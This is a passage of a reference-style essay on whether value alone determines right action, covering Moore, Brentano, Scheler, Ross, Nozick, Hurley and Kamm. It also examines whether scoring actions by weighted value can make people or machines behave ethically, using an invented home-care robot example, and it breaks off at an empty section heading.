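# Value as the sole basis of moral action, and whether scoring actions by value can make people or machines behave ethically

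## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In moral philosophy, value is how good or bad something is. Many philosophers have held that value settles what people ought to do, so anyone who knew how good each available action was would know all they needed to choose among them. G. E. Moore in England and Max Scheler in Germany developed two of the best-known versions of this idea early in the twentieth century. A more practical idea often accompanies it. If value can take the form of a number or a rank, then a person or a machine can behave ethically by scoring the available actions and picking the one with the best score. Jeremy Bentham sketched a calculus of pleasures and pains in 1789, and computer scientists have since written programs that score actions.

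Together the two ideas make one claim with two parts:

- Part A: value alone determines what it is right to do.
- Part B: a mechanism that gives each available action an ethical value, judged from some chosen perspective, and picks the highest can make the person or machine that uses it behave ethically.

A is about what makes an act right, while B is about what happens when somebody scores actions by value. A could be true even if nobody had ever scored anything. B could be true even if value were only part of morality, provided the scores ranked actions correctly.

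### The right, the good and the bearers of value

The right is what one ought to do, and the good is what has value. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its consequences, so the good determines the right. According to PhilPapers' *values and norms*, a ranking of actions on an evaluative scale determines, on this view, which of them are right and wrong. Some forms of virtue ethics also derive the right from the good, but they start from the goodness of the agent or of the motive that the action would show. Claim A is therefore broader than consequentialism, although most of the argument about it has concerned consequences.

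A is also a weaker claim than utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides the classic utilitarianism of Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. One of them, "evaluative consequentialism", is A in its consequentialist form. The word "evaluative" matters because a theory can judge acts only by their consequences without considering the value of those consequences, as would a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The other claims include that pleasure is the only good, that only the best consequences are enough to make an act right, and that a benefit to one person matters just as much as a similar benefit to another. Somebody who holds A can reject any of these, so a successful argument that pleasure is not the only good would refute hedonism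 but not A.

Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, and instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with the question of why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs is good because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking why, we eventually have to answer that something is simply good. That thing has intrinsic value, and the earlier things in the chain get their value from it.

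Philosophers disagree about which things are valuable for their own sake. Hedonists say only pleasure is. William Frankena's 1973 list has well over a dozen such things, including health, knowledge, friendship, freedom and a just distribution of goods. Health is hard to classify because one can value it for what it allows a person to do, count it as good outright, or hold that it is good for the person who has it while denying that a villain's good health makes the world any better. Christine Korsgaard objected in 1983 that the usual contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value confuses two distinctions. On her account, the opposite of instrumental value is final value, the value a thing has as an end, and a thing may have final value because of its relations to other things. Her example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Despite her objection, "intrinsic" still usually means "for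 its own sake".

The distinction matters when adding up scores. Suppose a pill is good because it protects health, and health is good only because it lets the patient enjoy her life. A total that includes the pill, the health and the enjoyment counts the same good three times.

Value can attach to an act, its outcome or its motive, and an action can be good in one of these respects but not in another. Ross, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Right and the Good* (1930), imagined a man who pays a debt only because he fears legal consequences. The creditor has the money and the man has done what he owed, yet many people would find nothing morally admirable in his doing it. Crisp, in *The Right and the Morally Good*, examines Ross's solution in detail. Ross used "right" for the thing done and "morally good" for the motive for doing it, so doing a right act may be a morally bad action, and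 doing a wrong act may be a morally good one. His first argument for this separation was that "I ought" implies "I can", and since nobody can summon a motive at a moment's notice, duty can only be a duty to do the act. Crisp doubts that this argument goes far enough, because a person who already has the good motive can perhaps act from it, and the argument does not rule out a duty to do so.

The distinction between an act and its outcome is also not always sharp. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* counts the action itself among its "overall consequences". By that definition, a lie can itself be a bad part of the outcome of lying, whatever else results.

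### The scoring mechanism

The mechanism in B fits on one line:

choose the a that maximises V(a)

Here a stands for any of the available actions, and V(a), the ethical value of the action, is the number or rank that the mechanism gives to it. When several values matter and the future is uncertain, a common way to work out V(a) is to take each possible outcome o in turn and add up

P(o | a) × [w₁v₁(o) + w₂v₂(o) + …]

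P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. The terms v₁(o), v₂(o) and so on are the outcome's scores on each value, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the values' weights.

Someone has to supply all five parts of this kind of value-based action selection: the list of actions, the forecast of outcomes, the values, the weights and the rule for choosing. An action missing from the list cannot be chosen, however good it would have been. The forecast gives the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities. The values are the features of an outcome that count for or against it, and the weights set how much each feature counts.

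*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a program for planning under uncertainty that separates forecasts from values. A judgement function takes a state of the world, an action and the state that follows, and returns the moral worth of that step. Another function combines these values with their probabilities into a single estimate of the moral worth to come. Because the judgement function takes the action as an input, its score can reflect what the machine did as well as the result.

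Taking the maximum is one possible rule for choosing an action. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, use a filter instead. Each agent has a profile that sets a threshold for every value, and the planner may use only actions whose results meet all the thresholds. In their worked example, the agent requires at least 1 on one value and at least 2 on another. A result that scores 1 and 3 passes, but one that scores 2 and 1 fails because a surplus on the first value cannot make up for a shortfall on the second, as it could if the scores were added. Philosophers call a rule that accepts any good enough option "satisficing". Wyner and his co-authors disclaim any plan for a "moral machine" that optimises, and they leave the choice between two equally executable actions to later work. B is more ambitious because it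 requires the best action. It also requires a system that selects an action, which *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, distinguishes from a system that judges one, for instance on a scale from "very ethical" to "very unethical".

The remaining term in B is "perspective", the standpoint that determines which values count and how much. It may be one agent's, a group's, a moral theory's or an impartial one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what is good for a particular person from what is good from everyone's point of view. The ranking of outcomes can change with the standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, in a competition, an act may be best from the agent's perspective while stopping it is best from an observer's. Perspective affects the values and weights in the formula, but the probabilities are meant to be the same for everybody.

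### Why neither part needs the other

B can be true even if A is false. If morality contains constraints, which forbid an act even when it would bring about more value, then A is false. A designer can still give every forbidden act a score so low that no benefit makes up for it. A machine that picks the highest-scoring act will then respect the constraints whenever its list includes a permitted act. The Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, includes the argument that utility functions, the numerical scores that maximisers work with, can implement theories similar to deontology, in which duties do not reduce to good results. The score in such a machine marks an act as forbidden but does not explain why it is forbidden.

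A modest version of B makes no claim about the machine's understanding. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) presents the Ethical Valence Theory, a method for automated vehicles, as an approach to "outwardly ethical behavior" in machines that have no knowledge of norms. According to the paper, the moral theories a designer might use are easier to implement than to select and justify to society. This version of B leaves the question of A to people.

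A can also hold where B fails, because what makes an act right need not be what people use to choose it. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone uses it to decide, and a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a comparison with golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but golfers need not calculate forces before a shot. Bentham did not expect people to run through his calculus before every moral judgement. Utilitarians often argue that most people in most circumstances should not try, since they are too likely to miscalculate and do harm. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the simplest act-consequentialism as using value both as the criterion and as the decision procedure. Consequentialists can also separate the two, and Hooker argues in *The Role(s)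 of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that they should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. If that is correct, value may determine which acts are right even though trying to score them makes people act worse.

### An invented case: the refused pill

The following case and its numbers are made up. A home-care robot brings a patient her evening pill, and she refuses it. The robot can take three actions, and its designers have scored each one on two values, the patient's health and her own choice.

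| Action | Health | Own choice | Total, equal weights | Total, health doubled | Total, choice doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | +2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Remind her again later | +1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tell the doctor | +3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

With equal weights, the robot reminds her later. If health counts double, as an anxious relative might want, it tells the doctor, and if her choice counts double, it accepts the refusal. The arithmetic is the same each time (multiply, add, take the largest), so the different results come from the perspective. The reminder scores highest when the weight on health is between two thirds and one and a half times the weight on choice, but the table doesn't specify the ratio between the two weights.

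The other parts of the mechanism also affect the robot's choice. The reminder's score of +1 depends on a forecast. If a pill taken is worth +3 for health, a missed pill is worth −2, and a reminder works 60 per cent of the time, the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1. If reminders work only 40 per cent of the time, the score falls to 0, and with equal weights all three actions tie. A different rule of choice can also change the outcome. A filter that rejects any action scoring below −1 on either value leaves only the reminder, even under the relative's doubled weight on health, which would otherwise have sent the robot to the doctor. Under any weights, the robot will not ask the patient why she refuses, because that action is not on its list.

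The table has no column for motive, so a nurse who followed it would get the same totals whether she cared about the patient or only feared a complaint.

Does value alone make one of the three actions right, or does the patient have a right to refuse that no total can outweigh? If she has such a right, can a ranking of outcomes reproduce it, and would the ranking then explain anything? Should designers write in the scores, or should a machine learn them from what people do and say? Can health and choice be measured on the same scale, so that −2 on one cancels +2 on the other? What happens when the scores are slightly wrong and the machine keeps choosing the highest-scoring action? If a robot picked the right action every time, would it be acting morally, or only doing what a moral agent would have done?

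## The case that value alone decides what is right

Suppose the designers of the pill robot knew for certain that a later reminder would have the best overall outcome of all the robot's options. Someone who holds claim A would say this is enough to decide that the robot should give the later reminder. If somebody objected that a rule forbids it, the holder of A would ask why anyone should follow the rule when doing so makes things worse.

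### The argument from the better outcome

The reasoning behind that reply has three premises:

1. An act makes a difference to the world only by what it realises, which includes the act itself and everything that follows from it.
2. Some of the results an agent can realise are better than others.
3. It cannot be wrong to bring about the better result instead of the worse one.

So an agent who brings about the best result open to her never acts wrongly.

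Premise 1 is a weak assumption if an act counts as one of its own results, because even someone who thinks lying is bad in itself can then accept it. People can accept premise 2 and still disagree about which things are good. Premise 2 also doesn't require every pair of results to be comparable, although the argument reaches no conclusion about pairs that aren't.

Premise 3 contains nearly the whole conclusion, and the other two premises mostly explain why someone might believe it. In a 1985 essay, Philippa Foot, a critic of utilitarianism, traced the theory's appeal to the idea that nobody could be right to choose a worse state of affairs over a better one. Nye, Plunkett and Ku (2015), in *Non-Consequentialism Demystified*, also find a seemingly "inexorable" connection between a state of affairs being good and there being reason to bring it about. But having a reason to do something does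 not guarantee that doing it is permissible. The pleasure of reading a friend's diary is a reason to read it, but reading it may still be wrong. Premise 3 needs the stronger claim that no other kind of reason ever defeats the reason to produce the best result.

Even if premise 3 is true, the argument does not establish a duty to maximise value. It establishes that the best act is permissible, but leaves open whether the second best is wrong. A maximiser has to add a fourth premise, that it is wrong to bring about a worse result when a better one is available. Many people would accept the third premise but not the fourth. They think that giving a kidney to a stranger and keeping it are both always permissible.

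The conclusion also doesn't establish that value alone decides what is right. McElwee, in work on the demands of consequentialism, points out that a theorist can accept that some reasons for action have sources other than the good, and still hold that promoting the good best always overrides them. That theorist agrees with the maximiser about every act but thinks that something besides value counts. Someone who holds that value alone decides what is right has to deny that reasons for action have any other source.

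### Brentano and the best attainable end

In an 1889 lecture to the Vienna Law Society, published in English as *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, the German philosopher Franz Brentano asked what gives morality its authority. He argued that a feeling of compulsion cannot be the source, because a miser feels compelled too. A command cannot be the source either, because we can always ask whether whoever issued it had the authority to do so, and a higher command raises the same question. He concluded that some acts of will must be right in themselves, much as some judgements are.

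An agent acts for the sake of ends, and any chain of means has to finish in something she wants for its own sake. People have different final ends, and Brentano thought nobody could seriously believe that a martyr under torture was pursuing the greatest possible pleasure. An agent therefore has to choose among ends. A rule to choose any attainable end is not enough, since many attainable things are better avoided. Brentano said the only adequate answer is to "choose the best among attainable ends".

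To explain "best", Brentano started from "good". Something is true if it is right to affirm it, and good if it is right to love it. We can recognise that some love is right, as we recognise a self-evident judgement, but loving something does not make it good. He imagined a species that loved error for its own sake and hated insight. If they only liked different foods from us, we would put it down to taste, but we would say that in hating insight they hated something good. The better of two things is then the one it is right to prefer for its own sake.

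Brentano admitted that this lets us make only a few comparisons. We can tell that a good thing is better than a bad one, that a whole good is better than part of it, and that an hour of a given joy is better than a moment of it. Outside such cases he had almost nothing to add. He did not know whether an act of insight was better than an act of noble love, and he ridiculed the idea that listening to a Beethoven symphony might give 127 times the pleasure of a good cigar.

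Brentano nevertheless concluded that, because goods add up, the right end in life is to promote the good as far as possible in everything our actions can affect, including other people and the distant future. He called this the highest command, on which all the others depend. He thought our inability to rank goods such as insight and love would do little harm, since both serve the wider good and neither should be neglected. That advice may help a person plan a life, but it does not help when they must choose between the two, because his command then requires a ranking that, by his own account, we often lack.

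### Moore's definition and what replaced it

In his review of the English translation (1903), Moore credited Brentano with seeing that the "one supreme rule" of practical ethics is always to do what will give the whole universe as much intrinsic value as possible. But he rejected Brentano's account of goodness. Moore argued that a beautiful lifeless object may well deserve love while having little or no value of its own, so how much a thing deserves love does not measure our duty to bring it into existence.

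He also objected to the view that one thing can be better than another only by containing more good parts or fewer bad ones. For example, pleasure in something bad gets worse as the pleasure increases. Moore's principle was that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of what its parts would be worth alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) puts this as a formula: if two parts have values a and b, and their combination has a further value c as a whole, the total is a + b + c. Moore applied this to deserved punishment. With invented numbers, let a man's vice be worth −10, his suffering −5, and the fit between them +8. The total is −7, which is better than the −10 of unpunished vice. A mechanism that scored only the vice and the suffering and added them would get −15 and reject the punishment. Moore could therefore hold that value decides what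 is right while denying that the value of a whole is just the sum of the values of its parts.

In *Principia Ethica*, also published in 1903, Moore defined duty in terms of value. He argued in its fifth chapter, *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, that "right" can mean nothing but "cause of a good result", and therefore that the end always justifies the means. On this view, our duty is the action that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative, and an action is permissible if it will cause no less good than any alternative.

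Moore defended the definition by elimination. He said that when we call an action our absolute duty, we mean that it is unique in value. It cannot be the only valuable thing in the world, or the most valuable, because every dutiful act would then have to be so, and only one thing can be. The remaining possibility, he thought, is that performing it will leave the world as a whole better off than any alternative would. The action's own value cannot settle whether this is so, because its effects may also have value, which counts just as much.

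An opponent has little reason to grant the first step. A woman who thinks she must keep a promise may agree that keeping it is unique, because it is the one thing she promised to do, yet have no view about its value. Ross similarly objected in *The Nature of Rightness and Obligation* that an ordinary person who calls it right to fulfil promises is not necessarily thinking of the total consequences.

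The definition also means that we can never be sure what our duty is, as Moore accepted. To show that an action was a duty, we would have to know all its effects throughout an infinite future, the value of each, and the same for every alternative. The alternatives include actions that never occurred to us, since Moore counted an action as possible if no known cause would prevent it once we thought of it. He hoped at most to find out which of a few likely alternatives is best, and he thought even that immensely difficult. He recommended keeping to generally useful rules, even though breaking one must sometimes produce more good.

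Bertrand Russell, reviewing *Principia Ethica* in *The Meaning of Good* (1904), used Moore's own best-known argument against his definition of what we ought to do as what will have the best results. Moore had argued that "good" cannot mean "pleasant", because "pleasure is good" tells us something and "pleasure is pleasure" does not. We can know that a thing is pleasant and still ask whether it is good. Russell pointed out that "ought" behaves the same way. Suppose a preacher proves that an action would have the best results, and a listener asks why he should do it. The preacher has to answer that one ought to do what will have the best results, and this answer adds something. If Moore's definition were correct, it would mean only that what will have the best results will have the best results.

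Russell went further and called the principle false. The world might have been better off if some people had been strangled in infancy, he wrote, but we can't blame the women who brought them up. He thought it was closer to the truth that we ought to choose the act whose results we can reasonably expect to be best, though he doubted that even this was quite right. He also noticed that Moore's advice about rules made more sense on this view than on Moore's own.

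Russell quickly persuaded Moore of his main point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Ethics* (1912), Moore treated "ought" as a separate concept from "good". He still believed that the right act is always one whose total consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative, but he now held this as a substantive claim. He thought that duty and the fully expedient always coincide, although the words differ in meaning. He allowed that someone could coherently believe that an act that maximises the good is wrong. He also no longer claimed to prove that egoism is self-contradictory.

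The change improved the theory. As a definition, claim A would only have repeated that the best results are the best, which gives nobody a reason to act. As a substantive claim, it can guide choice, but people can also deny it. Moore's support for it in *Ethics* amounts to asking us to imagine knowing that an action would leave the world worse overall than an alternative would. He found it self-evident that taking that action would be wrong. In *Principia Ethica* he had warned that the apparent truth of a proposition is a reason for holding it, but never a reason why it is true. So his intuition gives A some support, but not much against careful people who consider the same case and disagree. The encyclopedia adds that Moore seems to have considered only opponents who thought killing or lying wrong whatever the consequences. He did not discuss the more moderate view that such prohibitions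 can give way when enough good is at stake, which Ross later developed.

### Scheler's ranks of value

Routledge, which reissued Brentano's lecture in 2010 as *The Origin of Our Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, says it provided the basis for the theories of value of Scheler, Alexius Meinong and Edmund Husserl. Scheler developed the idea in a different direction from Moore. His *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values* (1913–16) is mainly an argument with Kant, who had looked for the moral law in the form of the will because he thought any ethics based on goods would depend on what people happened to want. Scheler agreed that ethics could not rest on such wants, but he thought we grasp values themselves in feeling, before and apart from any particular thing that has them.

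Scheler held that every ought rests on a value. Whatever has positive value ought to exist, and whatever has negative value ought not to. He called this the ideal ought. A duty arises when the ideal ought applies to someone whose will might resist it. In his view, values never rest on oughts, so a command cannot make anything good.

Scheler also ranked values, from the agreeable at the bottom, through the values of life, such as health and vigour, and the values of the mind, such as beauty, justice and knowledge, to the holy at the top. One sign of a higher value is that it can't be divided. Half a piece of cloth is worth roughly half as much as the whole, but half a painting is not half a work of art. Scheler's ranking therefore doesn't set how much of a lower value equals a higher one, whereas the weights in the scoring formula do.

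For Scheler, moral goodness belongs first to persons and their acts of will, and a will is good when it sets out to realise a higher value in preference to a lower one. He did not tell people to produce as much of the highest value as possible, and he did not judge the will by its success. Two people might produce the same results, one from love of the higher value and the other from calculation, and differ completely in moral worth. Goodness appears in the act while the agent attends to something else. A man who helps his neighbour in order to be good is attending to himself, which Scheler called pharisaism.

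Moore and Scheler both derive what we ought to do from value, but Moore places all the relevant value in how the world turns out, while Scheler places much of it in the act of willing. The view that value alone decides what is right is therefore broader than consequentialism. Scheler's version is also harder to put into a mechanism, because a score for outcomes leaves out what he thought most important.

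### Three ways from scores to verdicts

Even for people who rank outcomes, the ranking alone does not determine which acts are right. In an invented case, a woman has a free day after a flood in her town. The scores for her possible actions include everything of value, so her tiredness has already lowered the later scores.

| Action | Score | Maximising | Satisficing, threshold 50 | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
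| Go home | 20 | Wrong | Wrong | The worst of the four |
| Clear one house | 60 | Wrong | Permissible | 40 better than going home |
| Work until dark | 90 | Wrong | Permissible | 30 better than one house |
| Work all night | 100 | Right | Permissible | 10 better than stopping at dark |

A maximiser holds that the volunteers must work the all-night shift. On this view, as McElwee puts it in the case of helping strangers, doing anything less than the most we can is wrong. The volunteer who stopped at dark and the one who went home therefore both acted wrongly, though a maximiser can add that the first wrong was much smaller.

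Michael Slote proposed satisficing consequentialism in 1984, borrowing the term from economists. In his example, a hotel manager gives a stranded family a decent cabin without searching the list for the best one, and Slote thought that was morally good enough. On this view, the volunteer may stop after one house. This fits ordinary opinion better, but setting the threshold at 50 needs a justification beyond the scores themselves. If no act reaches the threshold, the natural solution is to permit the best one available.

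Ben Bradley raised a harder problem in 2006: satisficing seems to let people prevent good for no reason. The score already includes the volunteer's tiredness, so she cannot use it again to justify scoring 60 instead of 100. If only the threshold matters, she could even go out of her way to undo other people's work, provided the total stayed above 50. A satisficer can forbid this by letting people do less than their best only when doing better would be a burden to them. But then the burden counts twice, once in the total and once as an excuse, and the value of the outcome doesn't explain why it should count as an excuse.

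Alastair Norcross, who defends the scalar view at length in *Morality by Degrees* (2020), draws no line between right and wrong acts. On his view, acts are better or worse than their alternatives by some amount, and there is no further fact about which are right. A threshold at 50 would put acts scoring 49 and 51 in different categories and acts scoring 51 and 99 in the same one, although the second gap is 24 times as large. The scalar view avoids this oddity. Its drawback is that the volunteer who asks "must I stay?" learns only how much better each option would be. Norcross accepts this, since he thinks morality gives us reasons but doesn't require anything of us. Strictly speaking, the scalar view gives up claim A as well, because value cannot determine which acts are right if no acts are right.

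The disagreement has limited bearing on claim B. A mechanism that picks the highest-scoring action would have the volunteer work all night. The maximiser says this is required, Slote says it is permissible, and Norcross says it is the best thing she can do. All three would accept the mechanism's choice if the scores were correct, but they differ on how to judge a person or machine that does less.

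### Hurley's challenge

All three views start from a ranking of outcomes. Hurley (2017), in *Why Consequentialism's "Compelling Idea" Is Not*, asks why anyone should start there. The "Compelling Idea", essentially premise 3, is that it is always permissible to promote the best outcome. Many consequentialists treat it as common sense that their opponents have to explain away. Hurley replies that it is at best a controversial interpretation of ideas that really are common sense.

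The *Review of Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2026) identifies a slide from the claim that it is always right to do what's best to the claim that it is always right to do what brings about the best outcome. The first claim is easy to accept, but the second is much less obvious. It follows from the first only if the best thing to do is always whatever has the best outcome, which is the point in dispute. Suppose a woman asks a friend for his honest opinion of her novel. He might decide that the honest answer is best because she asked for it and deserves to be treated as an adult. He has weighed reasons for acting, but he need not have formed any view about whether the world goes better when she hears it.

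If this is correct, premise 3's plausibility comes from a different claim. Hurley says consequentialism then has to rely on its "roots", the outcome-centred theories of reason, desire and value that its defenders usually base it on.

The best reply is that the step from the best act to the best world is legitimate, because to act is to settle which of several possible worlds becomes actual. The honesty of his answer and the respect it shows are features of the world in which he gives it. So if they make the act best, they must also count in favour of that world, and the best act will be the one that belongs to the best world.

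But the reply is weaker than it appears. Suppose that if he answers honestly, word will spread and three other people will feel driven to flatter their friends. If honesty is part of what makes a world good, he would bring about more of it by lying. He may still think he should answer truthfully. To describe that choice as picking the best world, we would have to either rank worlds from his own standpoint, counting his honesty for more than other people's, or build his duty into the ranking that it was supposed to be derived from. Hurley (2018) argues separately that the theory of action does not support an outcome-centred view of reasons in the way the reply requires.

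Moore's question still has some force. If a man has counted honesty, respect and everything else of value, and telling the truth will still make the world worse, it is fair to ask what he thinks he is achieving. Hurley's opponents can ask this, but he doesn't contradict himself by having no answer in terms of outcomes, because he never agreed that the point of every act is to achieve something.

Hurley's examples do not count against every version of A. According to the review, he describes Kantians as explaining what is right by the value of freedom and of persons as ends in themselves, and Aristotelians as explaining it by the virtues and the value of friendship. None of these values presupposes a judgement about which acts are right. Someone who derives duties from them has given up Moore's version of A but may still hold a version close to Scheler's.

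## The case that duties, rights and persons limit the pursuit of value

Many opponents of claim A start from cases in which a person seems bound to do one thing although another would bring about more good. The friend who gave an honest opinion of the novel, for example, did not ask whether his answer would leave more honesty in the world. Some of the opponents' objections count only against maximising welfare, which is how well people's lives go, and a theory that also values other goods can answer them. Others count against any theory that judges acts by the value of their outcomes, and one or two count against deriving duties from value at all.

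### The promise and the extra unit of good

Suppose a woman has promised to do something for Edward that will bring him 1,000 units of good. By breaking the promise she could bring 1,001 units to James, to whom she has promised nothing, and the other effects of the two acts are equally good. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, used this case, with letters in place of names, against Moore, who would have to say that she must help James. Ross thought only a much larger difference could free her from the promise. He thought the same if breaking the promise would bring the 1,001 units to Edward himself. The promise still seems to count for something in that version, even though nobody else's good competes with Edward's.

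Ross thought other duties could outweigh a promise. If a man has agreed to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, he should prevent the accident. Moore would say this is because preventing it does more good. Ross said the man has duties both to keep promises and to relieve distress, and that relieving distress is more pressing here. He called these "prima facie" duties. Each counts morally for or against an act, and decides the matter unless other such duties outweigh it. His list included keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, not injuring others and doing good. Producing value is therefore only one duty among several. He complained that Moore treated other people as if they mattered only as possible beneficiaries, when a person may also be one's creditor, wife, child or friend.

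Utilitarians answered that Ross had left out the effect on people's general confidence in promises, which a kept promise strengthens and a broken one weakens. Suppose keeping the promise adds 20 units in this way and breaking it takes away 30. The totals are then 1,020 for keeping it and 971 for breaking it, so the utilitarian can recommend keeping it. Ross replied that, however large these effects are, the benefit to James can be raised to outweigh them. If James would get 1,051 units, breaking the promise produces a total of 1,021, and the utilitarian must again recommend breaking it for the sake of a single unit. Ross added a case in which general confidence plays no part, where two men are dying alone together and one has promised to do something for the other before he dies. He suspected that anyone who thought this promise had lapsed had not reflected on what a promise is.

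The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* retells several cases that W. A. Pickard-Cambridge put to Ross in 1932 in support of Moore's side. A man promises to replace a violinist's string by four o'clock the next day, but the violinist then falls ill and can never play again. A woman promises to pay a poor man $100 in six months, but after three months he wins the lottery. If a promise creates a duty simply by being a promise, some duty ought to remain in both cases, but most people see none. Ross answered that both parties to the first promise assumed it would lapse in such circumstances, and that the woman had promised to pay a poor man, but the winner was no longer poor. His opponents could suggest that we interpret promises this way because keeping them in such cases would do no good. They are probably right that the purpose of a promise helps to determine what it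 requires. But Edward's promise still serves its purpose, since keeping it would do him 1,000 units of good.

A more promising answer is that keeping a promise is good in itself, or that breaking one is bad in itself. If breaking the promise subtracts 50 units, helping James is worth only 951, so the woman should keep her word. Ross objected that he could find no goodness in a kept promise considered apart from its motive and results. Orsi (2012), in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts*, finds Ross's reasons inconclusive. He imagines two worlds with the same amount of pain, caused by violent acts in one and by natural causes in the other. Even knowing nothing about the motives behind the violence, we would prefer the world without it, but Ross has to call the two equally good.

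In *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), Ross conceded in places that a kept promise is a good thing, in the sense that it is fitting to be glad of it. But he held that it is good because there was a duty to keep it. If he is right, duty explains value in this case, and claim A has the explanation backwards. Orsi sees no obvious way to settle this. A good person keeps a promise because she made it, and one side can say that having made it makes the act right, while the other can say that it makes the result good. Ross's example therefore counts heavily against maximising welfare, but much less against a theory that lists promise-keeping among the goods. His view that duty comes first would count against every account founded on value, including Scheler's, but the example alone does not establish that view.

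### Rights and the surgeon

To match common opinion, a theory must weigh killing much more heavily than breaking a promise. In a case that Foot sketched in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later made famous, a surgeon has five patients who will soon die without new organs. A healthy man whose organs would suit all five comes in for a check-up. If the surgeon kills him and shares out his organs, four more people will survive than if the surgeon does nothing. Almost everybody thinks the surgeon must not do it.

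The American philosopher Robert Nozick offered an explanation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a minimal state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he made respect for individual rights the key standard for assessing what a state does. He treated rights as "side constraints", which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having rights respected as widely as possible. The surgeon's aim is good, but the man's right rules out this way of achieving it. In a passage that Essential Scholars (2022) quote, Nozick connected such rights with a person's ability to shape his life by an overall plan, which he thought gives a life its meaning. If the surgeon takes the man's organs, she ends his only life to serve other people's plans.

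*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The criticism seems fair. People's ability to plan their lives gives others a reason not to interfere, but it does not follow that no amount of good could justify interfering. Nozick left open whether one may violate a constraint to avoid a catastrophe. If one may, the rights he describes differ from Ross's duties mainly in how much it takes to outweigh them.

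Consequentialists often reply that if surgeons behaved like this, patients would avoid hospitals and more people would die. Critics then stipulate that nobody will ever find out. Consequentialists can answer that no real surgeon could be sure of this, and that a surgeon willing to consider it would be a danger to everyone. This is sound advice for real hospitals, but it gives the wrong reason for not killing the healthy man. He objects to being killed, and his objection would be just as strong if the killing stayed secret.

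So the consequentialist may prefer to count killing as bad in itself, in addition to the death it causes. Suppose each death has a badness of 1 and each killing adds k. Killing the man then has a badness of 1 + k and letting the five die has a badness of 5, so killing him is worse if k is above 4, which matches the usual verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* says that Nozick used the name "utilitarianism of rights" for a theory that counts the non-violation of rights as a good to maximise, and that such a theory is still consequentialist. Now suppose that murderers are about to kill the five and the surgeon can stop them only by killing the man. Five killings have a badness of 5(1 + k) and one has a badness of 1 + k, so killing him comes out better however large k is. No weight will reproduce a rule against killing one person to prevent five murders unless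 the weight depends on who does the killing.

### Violating a right to prevent violations

Consequentialists have turned this result against their opponents. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) describes a woman who could violate one person to prevent two other people from violating two more. Most of us think she must not do it. But if violations are bad, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to reduce their number.

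Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, traced the puzzle to an everyday idea of rationality. If someone has a goal, and one of her options is certain to achieve it better than another, she should take that option, other things being equal. A defender of constraints might reply that minimizing violations isn't her goal. She thinks each person should avoid committing violations, but nobody has to keep the worldwide number down. An egoist says something similar about personal advantage, and nobody finds his view paradoxical. Scheffler argued that the defender cannot give the same answer as the egoist. She thinks people should respect rights even when violating them would be to their advantage, so she must think violations objectionable from some standpoint wider than the agent's own interests. She then has to explain why nobody may commit one violation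 to prevent several.

Scheffler left open whether constraints can be defended. A defender could look for a justification beyond the badness of the acts that constraints forbid, or argue that being rational involves more than achieving goals. But Scheffler himself could not see what the further justification would be.

Frances Kamm proposed a defence of constraints on killing, and Thomas Nagel took it up. They distinguish what happens to people from what others may permissibly do to them. If it were permissible to kill one innocent person to stop five murders, all six people would be the kind of being that others may kill for that purpose. If it is impermissible, all six are inviolable, at least to that extent. The five murder victims keep this status because their murderers act impermissibly. More people die when the constraint is observed, but no one may be killed as a means of saving others.

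On this account, the constraint protects the potential victim, not the agent's moral purity. This explains an otherwise puzzling case, in which a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people and can stop it only by killing a sixth person. If the constraint were meant to minimize the number of people he kills, he should kill her. Kamm holds that he may not, because her right constrains him as it would anyone else.

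Shelly Kagan objected that inviolability is only one part of moral status. If we may kill one person to save five, people are less inviolable but more "saveable", because others may do more to rescue them. A defender of constraints must say that permission to use a person lowers her status more than a refusal to rescue her does, which someone who doubts the constraint may also doubt. It is also odd to argue that we have a status because it would be good to have it, as Nagel acknowledged, though he thought such an argument could be legitimate in ethics. Kamm and Nagel at least show how a person can hate murder and still refuse to commit one to prevent five. Their answer leaves room for part of claim A. If inviolability expresses the value of persons, duty may still come from value, but nobody can create more of this value by killing, because it consists in what is permissible, not in what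 happens.

### Whose loss and whose gain

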